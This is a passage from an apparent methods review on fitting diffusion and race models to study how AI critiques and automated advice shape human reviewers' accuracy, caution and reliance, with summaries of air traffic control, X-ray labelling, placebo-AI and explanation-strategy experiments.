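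A sign of a starting bias is that correct responses are faster than errors for one kind of item and slower for the other. A four-parameter version of the model in bmm estimates this bias, but it needs the mean and variance of response times for "flawed" and "sound" responses separately. A drift bias is easier to handle if the start is neutral, because the analyst can apply the basic formulas to flawed and sound items separately. In the earlier example, this would give drift rates toward the correct answer of 0.191 and 0.009. Their average, 0.10, measures information, and half their difference, 0.091, is the drift bias.

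### Hierarchical Bayesian fitting

Each reviewer sees only a few wrong critiques, which leaves little data for estimating that person's parameters. Wiecki, Sofer and Frank (2013) introduced *HDDM*, a Python package for this kind of problem. They pointed out that existing methods needed a large number of response times and gave only a single best value for each parameter. A Bayesian analysis instead starts from a prior, a range of values that seem plausible in advance, and updates it with the data to get a posterior, a range that shows the remaining uncertainty. A hierarchical version also estimates how the parameters vary across the whole group of reviewers, and uses this to improve each person's estimates.

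Each person's estimate becomes roughly a weighted average of their own result and the group's:

estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × group average

w = spread² / (spread² + SE²)

Here the spread is the standard deviation of the true values across reviewers, and SE is the standard error of the person's own result. Suppose the average drift rate with wrong critiques is 0.10, with a spread of 0.08. One reviewer's data give −0.15, which means wrong critiques mislead them about two times in three. If they saw only 20 wrong critiques, the standard error is about 0.10, their own result gets a weight of 39%, and the hierarchical estimate is about 0. If they saw 200 wrong critiques, the weight rises to 86% and the estimate is −0.12.

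This weighting makes it less likely that a few unlucky trials will be mistaken for copying, but it can also hide real copying. Programs usually model parameters as normally distributed across people. If most reviewers check the answers and a few always copy the verdict, the distribution isn't normal, and the weighting pulls the copiers' estimates toward everyone else's. The analyst should plot each person's accuracy on aid-wrong trials before trusting a group average.

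*Hierarchical Diffusion Models for Two-Choice Response Times*, by Vandekerckhove, Tuerlinckx and Lee, develops a version of the diffusion model that allows for unexplained differences between items as well as between people. In the critique experiment, this would keep a few unusually hard recipe questions from looking like an effect of the critiques.

Adriana Chávez De la Peña and Joachim Vandekerckhove combined hierarchical fitting with EZ-diffusion in 2025, and bmm includes their method. Earlier EZ studies usually calculated each person's parameters and then ran a statistical test on them, ignoring the uncertainty in each estimate. The new method treats accuracy and the mean and variance of response times as noisy data. The guide to bmm adds a correction for the long tail of slow responses, because with 100 trials the variance is far less reliable than it would be if response times were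 normally distributed. Without this correction, bmm would understate the uncertainty in its estimates.

### Current software

A standard package is enough for the critique experiment. EMC2 is a free R package for hierarchical Bayesian fitting, and Strickland and colleagues published a tutorial for it in April 2026. It includes the diffusion model, the linear ballistic accumulator and two other race models, and it runs much faster than the group's previous software. EZ-diffusion in bmm is even faster because it uses only summary statistics, but it discards most of the information in the response time distributions.

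HSSM, a Python package from the group behind HDDM, is useful for less standard models, such as one that allows for a critique appearing after the answer. These models may have no convenient formula for the probability of each response time, but HSSM can approximate that probability using neural networks trained on simulated decisions. BayesFlow, another Python package, trains a neural network to estimate parameters directly from a data set. The training can take a long time, but each later fit is fast, which helps when an analyst wants to fit the model to hundreds of simulated studies.

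The networks are reliable only for data similar to their training data. A network trained on perceptual decisions that take about a second may give estimates that look precise but are wrong for reviews that take ten seconds. An analyst should check the range of parameters used in training and, where possible, compare the results with a standard fit.

### Writing the aid's effect as a parameter

Analysts often estimate a separate drift rate for every kind of trial and subtract one from another afterwards. Strickland and colleagues recommend making the effect itself a parameter. Their own model of automated advice does this in a race model, with one parameter for how much advice speeds up the recommended answer and another for how much it slows the alternative. For the critique experiment, a similar formula in the diffusion model would be

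drift toward "flawed" = S × (v₀ + g × C) + p × K

S is 1 for a flawed answer and −1 for a sound one. C is 1 with a critique and 0 without one. K is the critique's verdict, coded as 1 for flawed, −1 for sound, and 0 if there is no critique. The unaided drift rate is v₀. The parameter g is the gain in checking, which is how much better reviewers judge the answer regardless of the verdict, and p is the pull of the verdict.

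| Trial | Drift toward "flawed" | Value if v₀ = 0.29, g = 0 and p = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answer, no critique | v₀ | 0.29 |
| Flawed answer, correct critique | v₀ + g + p | 0.48 |
| Flawed answer, wrong critique | v₀ + g − p | 0.10 |
| Sound answer, no critique | −v₀ | −0.29 |
| Sound answer, correct critique | −v₀ − g − p | −0.48 |
| Sound answer, wrong critique | −v₀ − g + p | −0.10 |

The gain in drift rate at reliability r, defined in the section on efficiency, is then g + (2r − 1)p. With a 90% reliable critic and the values in the table, the gain is 0.152, an improvement of about half. Since g is 0, all of it comes from following the critic's verdict, which is usually right. A researcher who reported only the average gain would miss this.

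In EMC2, the analyst enters these relationships as a table of weights, with a row for each kind of trial and a column for each parameter. They can then place a prior directly on p, test whether it is zero, or restrict it to positive values. Strickland and colleagues generally recommend such restrictions when theory fixes the direction of an effect, especially for rare trials with little data. A positive restriction could be reasonable for p but not for g, because a critique can distract people from the flaw, and restricting g to positive values would rule out this harm in advance.

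EMC2 estimates some parameters, including the thresholds of race models, on a logarithmic scale, and the choice of scale affects comparisons. A rise from 4 to 5 and a rise from 8 to 10 are equal on that scale, since both are 25%, but the second is twice as large on the ordinary scale. In the tutorial's example, participants judged whether aircraft would come into conflict, and in some blocks they also had to watch for certain call signs. This extra task raised their thresholds. On the logarithmic scale, the evidence favoured an equal rise with and without automated advice, but on the ordinary scale the rise was clearly larger without advice. An analyst should choose the scale before looking at the results.

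### Recovering known parameters

The simulations used to plan the experiment can also show whether the model separates g from p. The analyst simulates perhaps 60 reviewers with the planned number of trials, setting g to 0 and p to 0.19, then fits the model to their responses and repeats the process many times. If the fits often estimate g as clearly positive, there is a problem with the design or the model, and the same error could occur with real people.

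The guide to bmm describes a simulated study in which 20 people each did 100 easy and 100 hard trials, with average drift rates of 3.0 on easy trials and 1.5 on hard ones. The simulated people differed from one another, but the fitted model treated them as identical. It estimated the drift rates as 2.74 and 1.37, and neither estimate's 95% range included the true value. The ratio between the estimates was still two to one, so someone comparing the conditions would have got the relative difference right but been too confident about the values themselves.

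Recovery checks should also cover the comparison between models. The analyst can simulate critiques that change only caution, fit all the rival models, and count how often the comparison selects the caution model. Strickland and colleagues ran this kind of check on their model of people watching for rare events. They recovered the parameters accurately for the group and for individuals, and the comparison selected the model that had generated the data over one that was too simple.

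These simulations test only the fitting method, because the artificial reviewers' data are generated from the model itself. Accurate parameter recovery is therefore no evidence that real reviewers behave as the model assumes. They may instead reread the answer, or give up and guess.

### Comparing explanations

The next step is to fit models in which the critiques change only one thing.

| What the critiques change | What the model predicts |
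|---|---|
| Drift rate only | Correct critiques make reviewers faster and more accurate, and wrong ones can do the opposite |
| Caution only | Accuracy and response time rise or fall together, equally for correct and wrong critiques |
| Starting bias only | Reviewers follow the verdict most often in their fastest responses |
| Non-decision time only | Every response time changes by the same amount, and choices stay the same |

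The analyst should also fit a model with no effect and models that combine several effects, since a critique can plausibly raise the drift rate and lower caution at once. More flexible models nearly always fit better, so analysts compare models with an information criterion, a score that adds a penalty for flexibility to the misfit, and favor the model with the lowest score.

Criteria for comparing models can rank the importance of effects differently. Strickland and colleagues removed parts of their aircraft model one at a time. Removing the effects of automated advice worsened one criterion by 3,478 and another by 3,187. Removing the rise in thresholds from watching for call signs worsened them by 1,414 and 11,067, respectively. Both criteria therefore supported keeping both effects, but the advice effects mattered more by the first criterion and less by the second.

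Removing a third effect, which applied only when a special call sign appeared, made the smallest difference, at 1,102 and 804. Strickland and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the call sign appeared in only 10% of trials. Wrong critiques would be just as rare with a 90% reliable critic, so leaving their harm out of the model might barely worsen its overall score. The analyst should also compare the models on only the trials where the aid was wrong.

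Choosing a single model can create false confidence when several do about equally well. *Inclusion Bayes Factors for Mixed Hierarchical Diffusion Decision Models* averages over the models instead. Suppose four models start out equally probable, and after seeing the data their probabilities are 45% for a change in drift rate, 35% for a change in both drift rate and caution, 15% for a change in caution and 5% for no change. The models with a drift effect now total 80%, up from 50%, so the odds in favour of that effect have risen from 1:1 to 4:1. The models with a caution effect still total 50%, so the data are not evidence for or against that effect.

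A Bayes factor is the ratio by which the data change the odds between two hypotheses, and it can support a different conclusion from the posterior range. In one test in the aircraft study, the posterior probability that automated advice did not slow the alternative answer was below 1%, but the Bayes factor was 1.001, meaning the data barely changed the odds. Bayes factors depend heavily on the prior, so the analyst should report the prior and show how the Bayes factor changes with a wider or narrower one.

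### Testing predictions against the response times

The best of several models may still describe the data badly. To test this, the analyst simulates responses from the fitted model and compares them with the real ones, separately for each kind of trial. The comparison often covers accuracy and the times by which people had made 10%, 50% and 90% of their responses.

An invented example shows why averages over all responses are not enough. In one model, the verdict shifts the drift rate by 0.19, as before. In the other, it moves the starting point by 0.9 toward the verdict and leaves the drift rate at 0.29. Caution is 4.78 in both models.

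| | Verdict shifts the drift rate | Verdict shifts the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with correct critiques | 91% | 91% |
| Accuracy with wrong critiques | 62% | 62% |
| Mean decision time when following a wrong critique | 5.6 s | 3.4 s |
| Mean decision time when overruling a wrong critique | 5.6 s | 6.1 s |
| Accuracy with wrong critiques, slowest responses only | 62% | 80% |

As with the red banner, asking people to slow down would not help much unless the bias is in the starting point. An analyst who fitted only the first model and checked only its accuracy could easily recommend the wrong remedy.

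When an analyst applies the EZ-diffusion formulas separately to each person and condition, the formulas convert accuracy and the mean and variance of response times into three parameters. Those parameters reproduce the three inputs exactly, even if the person copied half the answers instantly and took ten seconds over each of the rest, so the match can't show whether the model fits. To check the fit, the analyst has to look at something the formulas did not use, such as the shape of the response time distribution or the speed of errors. In the hierarchical version, bmm's standard check shows only the mean response time, so the user has to request the variance and accuracy separately.

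After these checks, the analyst looks at the positive controls. Requests for speed, for example, should have lowered caution. It is harder to say whether they should have changed nothing else, and most of the evidence about the models' validity depends on the answer.

### The blinded test

*The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* (Dutilh, Annis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether experts could tell from the data alone what an experimenter had changed. Twenty psychology students each judged the direction of moving dots about 2,800 times. The experimenters varied the difficulty of the displays, asked for speed in some blocks and accuracy in others, and in some blocks made one direction twice as common as the other.

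From these responses they built 14 data sets, each comparing two conditions. In one data set the conditions did not differ, and the others covered every combination of changes in difficulty, caution and bias. Seventeen teams, each using a different procedure, analysed the data without knowing what differed. For each data set, they judged whether ease, caution, bias and non-decision time differed between the conditions, and in which direction, making 56 judgements per team.

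The teams were right 71% of the time on average. A team that always answered "the same" would have scored 52%, because the experimenters left more than half of the quantities unchanged and never changed non-decision time. The best team scored 84% with EZ2, an extension of EZ-diffusion that allows for starting bias. More complex versions of the diffusion model did no better than simple ones.

The teams' errors differed by model. When only the instructions about speed and accuracy differed, teams using the diffusion model tended to find a change in non-decision time as well as caution, while teams using the linear ballistic accumulator tended to find a change in ease. Most teams also failed to detect the intended bias in three data sets, but there was probably none to detect, because the students in those data sets had shown no measurable bias when asked to be accurate.

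Dutilh and colleagues then rescored the answers under two other assumptions about the instructions. Under the first, people asked to be accurate also try harder, so ease counts as a correct answer. Under the second, they take longer to press the key, so non-decision time counts as correct.

| Method | Instructions change caution only | Caution and ease | Caution and non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
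| Simple diffusion model (5 teams) | 74% | 78% | 83% |
| Full diffusion model (5 teams) | 73% | 77% | 78% |
| Linear ballistic accumulator (5 teams) | 66% | 76% | 56% |
| Rules of thumb, no fitted model (2 teams) | 74% | 84% | 66% |

The middle column leaves out three data sets in which the change in difficulty and the supposed change in effort would have worked against each other. The diffusion and accumulator teams each scored best under the assumption that matched their typical error, so we can't tell from the scores which assumption is true.

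The diffusion model looks much better if the judgements about non-decision time are left out. Seven of the ten teams using it were then right at least 83% of the time, and one reached 93%, while the accumulator teams scored between 52% and 67%. Dutilh and colleagues caution that they chose this comparison after seeing the results. The study also covered only one fast perceptual task with two conditions at a time, so it is weak evidence about people checking arithmetic.

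### When instructions change the drift rate

Other studies had already found that an experimental change meant to affect one parameter can also alter the estimates of others. Dutilh and colleagues describe an experiment by Andreas Voss and colleagues (2004) in which people judged the colour of squares. Each change to the task affected the intended parameter, but making people more cautious also lengthened the estimated non-decision time. In a memory experiment by Nina Arnold and colleagues (2015), a change meant to affect caution also affected the drift rate and non-decision time in the full diffusion model, though not in EZ-diffusion.

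The change in drift rate is the most serious problem for research on aids. Rae, Heathcote and colleagues argued in *The Hare and the Tortoise* (2014) that pressure to be fast can change the evidence itself. If so, a higher drift rate with an aid may mean only that reviewers felt less hurried or more responsible.

In the critique experiment, this possibility weakens claims about g more than claims about p. Suppose g is 0.05, and asking unaided reviewers to be accurate also raises their drift rate by 0.05. The apparent gain in checking is then no larger than the effect of that instruction. A p of 0.19 means that correct critiques help and wrong ones do harm. Extra effort can't produce this pattern, because it should raise the drift toward the right answer whether the critique is correct or wrong. Effort may still influence p, since tired reviewers might rely more on the verdict.

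The choice of model can also affect the conclusion. In the blinded test, accuracy instructions raised the estimates of caution and information in accumulator fits, but those of caution and non-decision time in diffusion fits. If an aid produces the same pattern, the researcher should not claim that it improved information. A change in non-decision time is also poor evidence that people spent longer opening or reading the aid if their caution changed too.

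### What defenders of the models reply

One reply is that the instructions are at fault. People told to be accurate probably do concentrate harder, in which case a higher estimated drift rate reflects a real change. This is plausible, but it makes the models harder to test, because almost any unexpected result could be a side effect of the instructions. Dutilh and colleagues cite independent evidence from brain recordings by Gerhard Rinkenauer and colleagues (2004), suggesting that requests for speed or accuracy also affect the stage at which people prepare and make their response. Some of the changes in non-decision time may therefore be real.

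Practice may reduce the side effects. In a moving-dots task, an emphasis on accuracy at first raised people's caution, drift rate and non-decision time, but after training over several sessions it raised only their caution. This is another reason to let reviewers practise until their performance is stable before the main trials.

Defenders can also say that the blinded test was unusually hard. Researchers normally know what they changed, and can hold a parameter constant when they have good reason to think it did not change. In the critique experiment, for example, the analyst can hold caution equal on aid-correct and aid-wrong trials. It would not be safe to assume that non-decision time is equal on aided and unaided trials, because a critique gives people more to read.

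Dutilh and colleagues still recommend the models for ordinary use. Even the two teams that fitted no model relied on rules they had learned from working with such models. One of them scored 91% when changes in effort counted as correct, using mainly accuracy and the median response time. An oversight researcher could therefore start by comparing these two measures for reviewers with and without critiques. If reviewers with critiques are more accurate and no slower, greater caution alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, and a fitted model that attributes the improvement to caution alone needs a closer look.

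## What fitted models have found about automated advice and explanations

The clearest findings about advice come from simulated air traffic control. In a 2021 experiment, Strickland and colleagues asked 24 people (average age 22) to judge whether two aircraft on crossing paths would pass too close to each other. Each person made 2,400 of these judgments over two days. They worked alone in half the blocks, and in the other half an automated aid displayed "CONFLICT" or "NON-CONF" beside each aircraft. The aid was right 90% of the time, about as often as participants working alone. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the aid made mistakes.

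### What the aid did to accuracy and time

Strickland and colleagues compared each kind of aided trial with matched unaided trials.

| | With the aid | Matched trials without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the aid was right | 94% | 89% |
| Accuracy when the aid was wrong | 73% | 89% |
| Mean time for a correct response when the aid was right | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Mean time for a correct response when the aid was wrong | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

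The aid raised overall accuracy from 89% to about 92% but saved no time. It also changed which mistakes people made. In a thousand decisions, the aid would be wrong about 100 times. At these rates, participants would make the same mistake 27 times, up from 11 when working alone, while their errors on the other 900 decisions would fall from 99 to 54. For an organisation that employs reviewers to catch an aid's mistakes, the rise from 11 to 27 may matter more than the fall in total errors.

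The experiment's scoring similarly suggests that participants relied on the aid slightly too much. In aided blocks, they gained one point for each correct decision, lost one for wrongly rejecting the advice and lost nine for wrongly accepting it. With the average accuracies above, a block of 600 trials would earn about 373 points. Someone who ignored the aid, with 89% accuracy, would earn about 415, and someone who copied every recommendation would earn nothing. Participants knew that wrongly accepting advice carried a much larger penalty than wrongly rejecting it, but they did not know the exact weights.

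The formula in the section on fitting splits the effect of a critique into a gain in checking, g, and a pull toward the verdict, p. If caution was constant, applying the formula to the accuracies here gives a p of about 42% of the unaided drift rate and a g of about −10%. These estimates are rough because the conversion treats 24 people as one and uses the diffusion model, which Strickland and colleagues did not fit. Still, there is no sign that the aid helped people read the display, which is unsurprising because the aid showed only a verdict.

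The participants who gained the most accuracy from correct advice also tended to lose the most from wrong advice, with a correlation of 0.79. One explanation is that people differ mainly in how much they rely on advice. If so, an organisation could not easily select reviewers who benefit from an aid but are not misled by it. People who are worse at the task may also respond more to advice, whether it is correct or wrong.

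### Excitation and inhibition

To explain how the advice affected decisions, Strickland and colleagues fitted a linear ballistic accumulator, the race model in which each answer has its own running total. Advice can make the recommended answer's total climb faster, which they call excitation, or make the other answer's total climb more slowly, which they call inhibition. They measured both effects by comparing how fast the totals climbed on aided trials and on the matched unaided trials.

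An invented example shows why response times are needed to tell whether advice speeds up the recommended answer's total or slows down the other's. Without advice, the right answer's total climbs at an average of 1.2 a second and the wrong answer's at 0.8. Each rate varies between trials with a standard deviation of 0.4, and each total has to climb 2.4 to reach the threshold. Advice either adds 0.3 to the recommended answer's rate or subtracts 0.3 from the other's.

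| | Accuracy | Time for the right answer to reach the threshold at its average rate |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 76% | 2.0 s |
| Right advice, excitation | 89% | 1.6 s |
| Right advice, inhibition | 89% | 2.0 s |
| Wrong advice, excitation | 57% | 2.0 s |
| Wrong advice, inhibition | 57% | 2.7 s |

Accuracy depends only on the difference between the two rates, so excitation and inhibition of equal size affect it equally. But excitation speeds up responses when the advice is right, while inhibition slows them when the advice is wrong. The participants were no faster with right advice and nearly half a second slower with wrong advice, which looks like inhibition.

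In the model Strickland and colleagues fitted, the estimated effects of inhibition were 9.8 to 13.2 times their uncertainty, compared with 2.1 to 2.7 times for excitation. In simulations from the model, inhibition produced most of the benefit of right advice and most of the harm from wrong advice. It also appeared more consistently across participants than excitation did. People with more inhibition gained more accuracy from the aid, and people with more excitation lost more accuracy when it failed.

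Strickland and colleagues suggest that people used inhibition because it is safer. Strong excitation could carry the recommended answer to its threshold before the person had taken in anything about the aircraft. Inhibition only holds back the other answer, so the recommended one still needs evidence from the display. A similar imbalance appears in the Stroop task, where people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed. The word "red" in green ink slows people a lot, while "green" in green ink speeds them only a little. The comparison is imperfect because people in a Stroop task are supposed to ignore the word, whereas the air traffic participants had good reason to use the advice.

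However, inhibition is only a partial safeguard. People who show it have looked at the task before answering, but in the invented example wrong advice lowers accuracy to 57% either way. The real participants' errors more than doubled when the aid was wrong, even though inhibition dominated. Reviewers who have evidently read the material may therefore still follow a bad recommendation.

Right advice may also have failed to save time because reading "CONFLICT" probably takes a moment longer than ignoring the row of symbols that replaced it on unaided trials. Strickland and colleagues gave each person a single non-decision time for all conditions, so the model could not directly represent this delay. If reading the advice took 0.2 seconds and excitation saved 0.2 seconds, response times would hardly change and the model would underestimate excitation. The slow correct responses to wrong advice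 are harder to explain this way, because participants had to read the advice whether it was right or wrong. So the evidence that inhibition occurred is stronger than the evidence that excitation was small.

A diffusion model could not separate the two effects, because it would represent both as the same drift bias toward the advice. The overall slowing from inhibition would probably appear as greater caution. A researcher who wants to know whether an aid can trigger decisions by itself should therefore also fit a race model.

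### Why caution barely changed

Strickland and colleagues found no clear difference between people's thresholds with and without an imperfect aid in the first session. In the second, thresholds were slightly lower with the aid, but simulations suggested that this hardly affected performance. The researchers had thought that people might raise their thresholds with the aid to reduce the noise in their own judgement. Others might expect people to lower them because a machine is helping. The study could have detected either change because aided and unaided trials came in separate blocks.

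Accuracy rose by 5 points when the aid was right and fell by 16 points when it was wrong. This is also evidence against a general change in caution, which would have moved accuracy in the same direction in both cases.

The heavy penalty for accepting wrong advice may have kept people careful. They also saw an error message after every mistake and, at the end of each aided block, how often they had wrongly agreed and wrongly disagreed with the aid. Few real reviewers get such prompt feedback. However, aids can make people less careful. For their 2026 tutorial, Strickland and colleagues refitted data from the experiment that added a search for special call signs, described in the section on fitting. In the blocks without the search, thresholds were lower with the aid than without it.

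### When people let the aid trigger the decision

The aid in the 2021 study was about as accurate as its users. *Automated decision aids* (2023), a follow-up, compared aids that were 75% and 95% reliable. Participants treated the less reliable aid mainly as an advisor. With the 95% aid, they accumulated evidence directly from the recommendation, so the aid could help trigger a response. Participants who did this more also reported more trust in the aid. The 2021 study had found no significant link between trust and how much the aid affected someone's performance, but with 24 participants, a link could easily have gone undetected.

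According to the 2026 tutorial's summary of the two studies, people rely largely on inhibition when the aid is no better than they are, and start to use excitation when it is more reliable than they are. This is sensible for someone who wants to be right as often as possible, but less reassuring for oversight, where an AI system may well be better than its reviewer on most items and the reviewer's job is to catch the exceptions. If the pattern carries over to oversight, improving a monitor could make reviewers' decisions less independent of it, even if their instructions stay the same.

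A second duty may reduce this excitation. In the call-sign experiment, the refitted model estimated more excitation in the ordinary blocks than in the call-sign blocks, and the data raised the odds of a difference by a factor of about 15. Strickland and colleagues consider this a useful adaptation, because a fast answer to the conflict question would leave no time to notice the call sign. A reviewer who has to look for a rare, serious violation might similarly be slower to act on an "approve" recommendation. But the evidence is thin, because separate tests of each type of block slightly favoured no excitation, and the estimate for the call-sign blocks was below zero, which makes little sense as a measure of excitation.

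### Advice labelled as human or AI

A second line of work keeps the advice much the same but changes what people believe about its source. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online looked at X-rays and said whether they agreed with advice such as "AI: Fractured". In another block, they saw the same images with advice supposedly from other participants. The analysis included 46 people, with 196 images per block, and about 65% of the advice was right.

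In this first experiment, people agreed with 82% of right advice and 26% of wrong advice. The label had no detectable effect on how often they agreed, but they responded 90 milliseconds more slowly when the advice was labeled as coming from AI. A second experiment, also with 46 people, attributed the human advice to trained radiologists. People again responded more slowly to AI advice, by 47 milliseconds. They also agreed slightly less often with the AI than with the radiologists (88% against 92%) when the advice correctly said that a bone was not fractured.

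Van Maanen and colleagues fitted eight versions of the linear ballistic accumulator to each experiment. In the first experiment, the best version had the same accumulation rates for both labels but different thresholds. In the second, the best version let the rates differ, but the estimated rates were almost identical. They conclude that people are more cautious with AI advice and do not treat it as weaker evidence.

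This is compatible with the air traffic results, where advice changed the rates and hardly affected the thresholds, because the two studies compare different things. Strickland and colleagues compared advice with no advice, so the change in rates reflects what a recommendation adds. Van Maanen and colleagues gave recommendations in both blocks, so their comparison isolates the effect of the label. A recommendation could easily pull people toward its answer while an "AI" label makes them a little more careful. An experiment with three blocks (no advice, human advice and AI advice) could measure both effects.

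In the air traffic study, the conclusion about caution is weaker than the one about rates. The next table gives the estimated distance to the threshold for each response.

| | Agree, human advice | Agree, AI advice | Disagree, human advice | Disagree, AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, advice right | 3.51 | 3.90 | 3.68 | 3.83 |
| Experiment 1, advice wrong | 2.58 | 2.84 | 4.43 | 4.57 |
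| Experiment 2, advice right | 4.18 | 4.37 | 3.13 | 3.01 |
| Experiment 2, advice wrong | 2.90 | 3.03 | 4.23 | 4.43 |

The distance is longer for AI advice in seven of the eight comparisons, but the model's estimated probabilities for the increases in the second experiment are only 70% to 83%.

A more serious difficulty is that the thresholds depend on whether the advice was right, which people cannot know when they set them. Strickland and colleagues kept thresholds equal across types of aircraft pair for the same reason. Models with this restriction fitted clearly worse when Van Maanen and colleagues tried them, which suggests that the thresholds in the winning models were partly making up for something those models lacked. In three of the four rows, the incorrect response has a much lower threshold, so the missing feature may involve the speed of errors.

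None of the eight models allowed non-decision time to differ between the two labels either. A longer non-decision time would slow responses without changing choices, which is the pattern in the first experiment. People may have spent extra time on the AI label before they started to weigh the image. These results are not a good reason for an organisation to count on an "AI" label to make reviewers more careful.

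### An AI that did nothing

In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) took the manipulation of belief further by using no AI. Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and pressed a key to say which of two letters it was, while electrodes on their fingers recorded their skin's electrical activity. The pace of the task was always random, but in one condition the researchers told participants that an AI was using these readings to adapt it. In the other, they told them that the AI was off and the pace was random.

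The 58 people in the performance analysis did slightly better when they thought the AI was on. They averaged 604 milliseconds rather than 611, and were right 90.07% of the time rather than 89.35%. In a fitted diffusion model, the improvement came from a higher drift rate and slightly greater caution. The imaginary AI gave no information about the letters, so the extra drift presumably came from attention or effort.

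If reviewers with an oversight aid show a higher drift rate than reviewers without one, the difference may therefore reflect the encouragement of having an AI on their side. But the effect in this experiment was small, as the average accuracies imply a rise of only about 4% in the product of drift rate and caution. Practice had a larger effect, since people were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment. Expecting help also could not explain the air traffic results, because it should not make people worse when the advice is wrong.

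Expectations may not have caused the effect. Kloft and colleagues told half the participants that the AI would harm their performance and raise their stress, yet they still expected to do better with it. Afterwards, 10 of the 64 participants said they had not believed in the AI, and another 27 were partly suspicious. The benefit did not vary with how much people had believed in the AI. The uninformative sentence suggested earlier as a negative control would help to detect the effect whatever its cause, provided that the sentence also carries an AI label.

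### A drift rate without a right answer

Some researchers use the diffusion model to study trust in AI without asking participants to check anything. In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) gave 102 Colombian students 30 short scenarios in which they might want guidance, some about facts and others about personal relationships. The students moved a slider between an AI chatbot and a human adviser to show which they would rather consult.

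The two boundaries in this model stand for choosing the AI and choosing the human. The average drift rate was −1.26 (toward the AI) for factual scenarios and 0.70 (toward the human) for social ones. The starting point was close to neutral in both, so the students did not start out favoring either adviser, and their preference depended on the type of scenario.

These numbers measure how strongly and quickly people preferred a source. In a study of oversight, drift rates measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, but no choice in this experiment was right or wrong. A student with a strongly negative drift rate might be very good or very bad at noticing a chatbot's errors. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas suggest that quick preferences for AI reflect a lack of critical scrutiny, but their experiment can't test this because it included no AI answers to scrutinise.

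They also report a correlation of 0.74 between a scenario's drift rate and where students put the slider, and take it as evidence that drift rate reflects confidence. Part of this correlation follows from the method, because the slider position determines which adviser the student has chosen, and the model estimates the drift rate from those choices. The response times also measure decision time less cleanly than those in a keypress task, because each one includes reading a scenario and dragging a slider. The estimated non-decision time was 2.4 seconds, several times as long as a whole response in the letter task.

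### Explanations and the choice of strategy

People can reason from an explanation in several ways, whereas a one-word recommendation leaves them little choice about how to use it. *Rules or Weights* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) describes CoXAM, a model meant to predict which way of reasoning a person will use and how long it will take.

Their participants had to predict how an AI would classify a wine or a mushroom from a few measurements. One kind of explanation listed a weight for each measurement, so that multiplying and adding gave the answer. Another was a small decision tree, with rules such as whether the alcohol content is above 11%. From interviews with 24 students, Rawshan and colleagues identified three strategies for this task:

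- approximate calculation, in which people multiply the larger weights and values and add up the results;
- feature attribution, in which they skip the arithmetic and go by a rough sense of which measurements count for or against;
- tree traversal, in which they follow the branches of the decision tree, from the screen or from memory.

Each strategy produces a quantity of evidence, e, which CoXAM puts into the diffusion equations. With the noise set to 1, they are

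P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ae))

mean decision time = (a / e) × tanh(ae)

P is the probability of giving the answer that the strategy favours. These are the formulas from the section on the diffusion model in another form, except that a is now the distance from the starting point to one boundary, which is half the distance it stood for there. In CoXAM, a represents the effort that a person chooses to put in.

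For the two strategies based on weights, e is the size of the total contribution divided by the sum of the sizes of the individual contributions. Suppose three measurements contribute +6, −2 and +1, so e is 5/9, or 0.56. With an effort of 2, the person gives the favoured answer 90% of the time and takes 2.9 seconds on average. If the contributions are +4, −2 and −1, they nearly cancel out and e is only 0.14. With the same effort, the person then gives the favoured answer 64% of the time and takes 3.9 seconds on average.

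CoXAM then adds a second for each item that the person reads and two seconds for each explicit calculation. These are rounded figures from earlier research on reading and arithmetic. A memory component determines whether someone can recall a weight or a branch when the explanation is not on the screen. Finally, the model gives each strategy a value:

value = probability of being right − (cost of a second × expected time)

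A small neural network learns by trial and error to choose the strategy and level of effort with the highest value. In the wine task, with the explanation on screen, CoXAM's simulated users were right 75.5% of the time and took 11.2 seconds when using feature attribution, compared with 72.1% and 8.7 seconds when using the tree. The tree is therefore the better choice for someone who would give up more than about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy to save a second. For this reason, the model mostly chose the tree when participants saw both kinds of explanation on different trials.

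Rawshan and colleagues tested CoXAM against 340 people recruited online, each of whom made 40 of these predictions. They fitted three parameters to each person's choices: the noise, how easily memory fails and the penalty for taking time. Across 12 conditions, the simulated users' accuracy was typically within two percentage points of the real participants'. For mushrooms, the model also reproduced a drop in accuracy when people had to remember the tree. They were right 78.7% of the time with the tree in front of them, but only 63.9% from memory. People who had learned from weights did about as well with the weights hidden as with them on screen.

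The predicted times have much less support, because Rawshan and colleagues fitted the model to choices alone and say that they did not aim to match response times precisely. The diffusion equations are therefore an assumption about how time and accuracy are related. Strickland and colleagues estimated how fast real people gained information from advice, but Rawshan and colleagues did not estimate this for explanations. They also inferred the 340 participants' strategies from the model, because nobody recorded them.

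For decision trees, CoXAM calculates evidence by adding up the distances between the measurements and the cutoffs at each branch, so every extra branch adds evidence. Apart from the effects of reading time and the risk of forgetting, it therefore predicts that people will follow a longer path more accurately. The opposite seems more likely, since one wrong turn is enough to reach the wrong answer.

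Overseeing an AI requires recognizing its mistakes as well as predicting its output. A person who understood the wine classifier perfectly would get full marks in this experiment for predicting all its answers, including the wrong ones, even if they didn't notice that any were wrong. To measure oversight, the model would also need to represent the person's own knowledge of wine, an extension that Rawshan and colleagues list as future work.

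CoXAM raises a problem for fitting a single drift rate to reviewers who see explanations. If some reviewers do the arithmetic and others go by impression, the average drift rate may describe neither group. An aid could also raise the average by leading people to change strategy, without making any strategy work better. Asking some participants to think aloud, as Rawshan and colleagues did, is a simple way to find out whether this is happening. None of the fitted models described here covers critiques, but a study of critiques would need the same check.

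### Whether friction removes a starting bias

In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) recommend making people scrutinise AI answers by showing them structured disagreement between several AI agents, including one that plays devil's advocate. Using the diffusion model, they argue that people have learned from fluent answers to start close to the "accept" boundary, so they need very little evidence to agree. They expect visible disagreement to return the starting point to neutral, so that people have to rely on the evidence.

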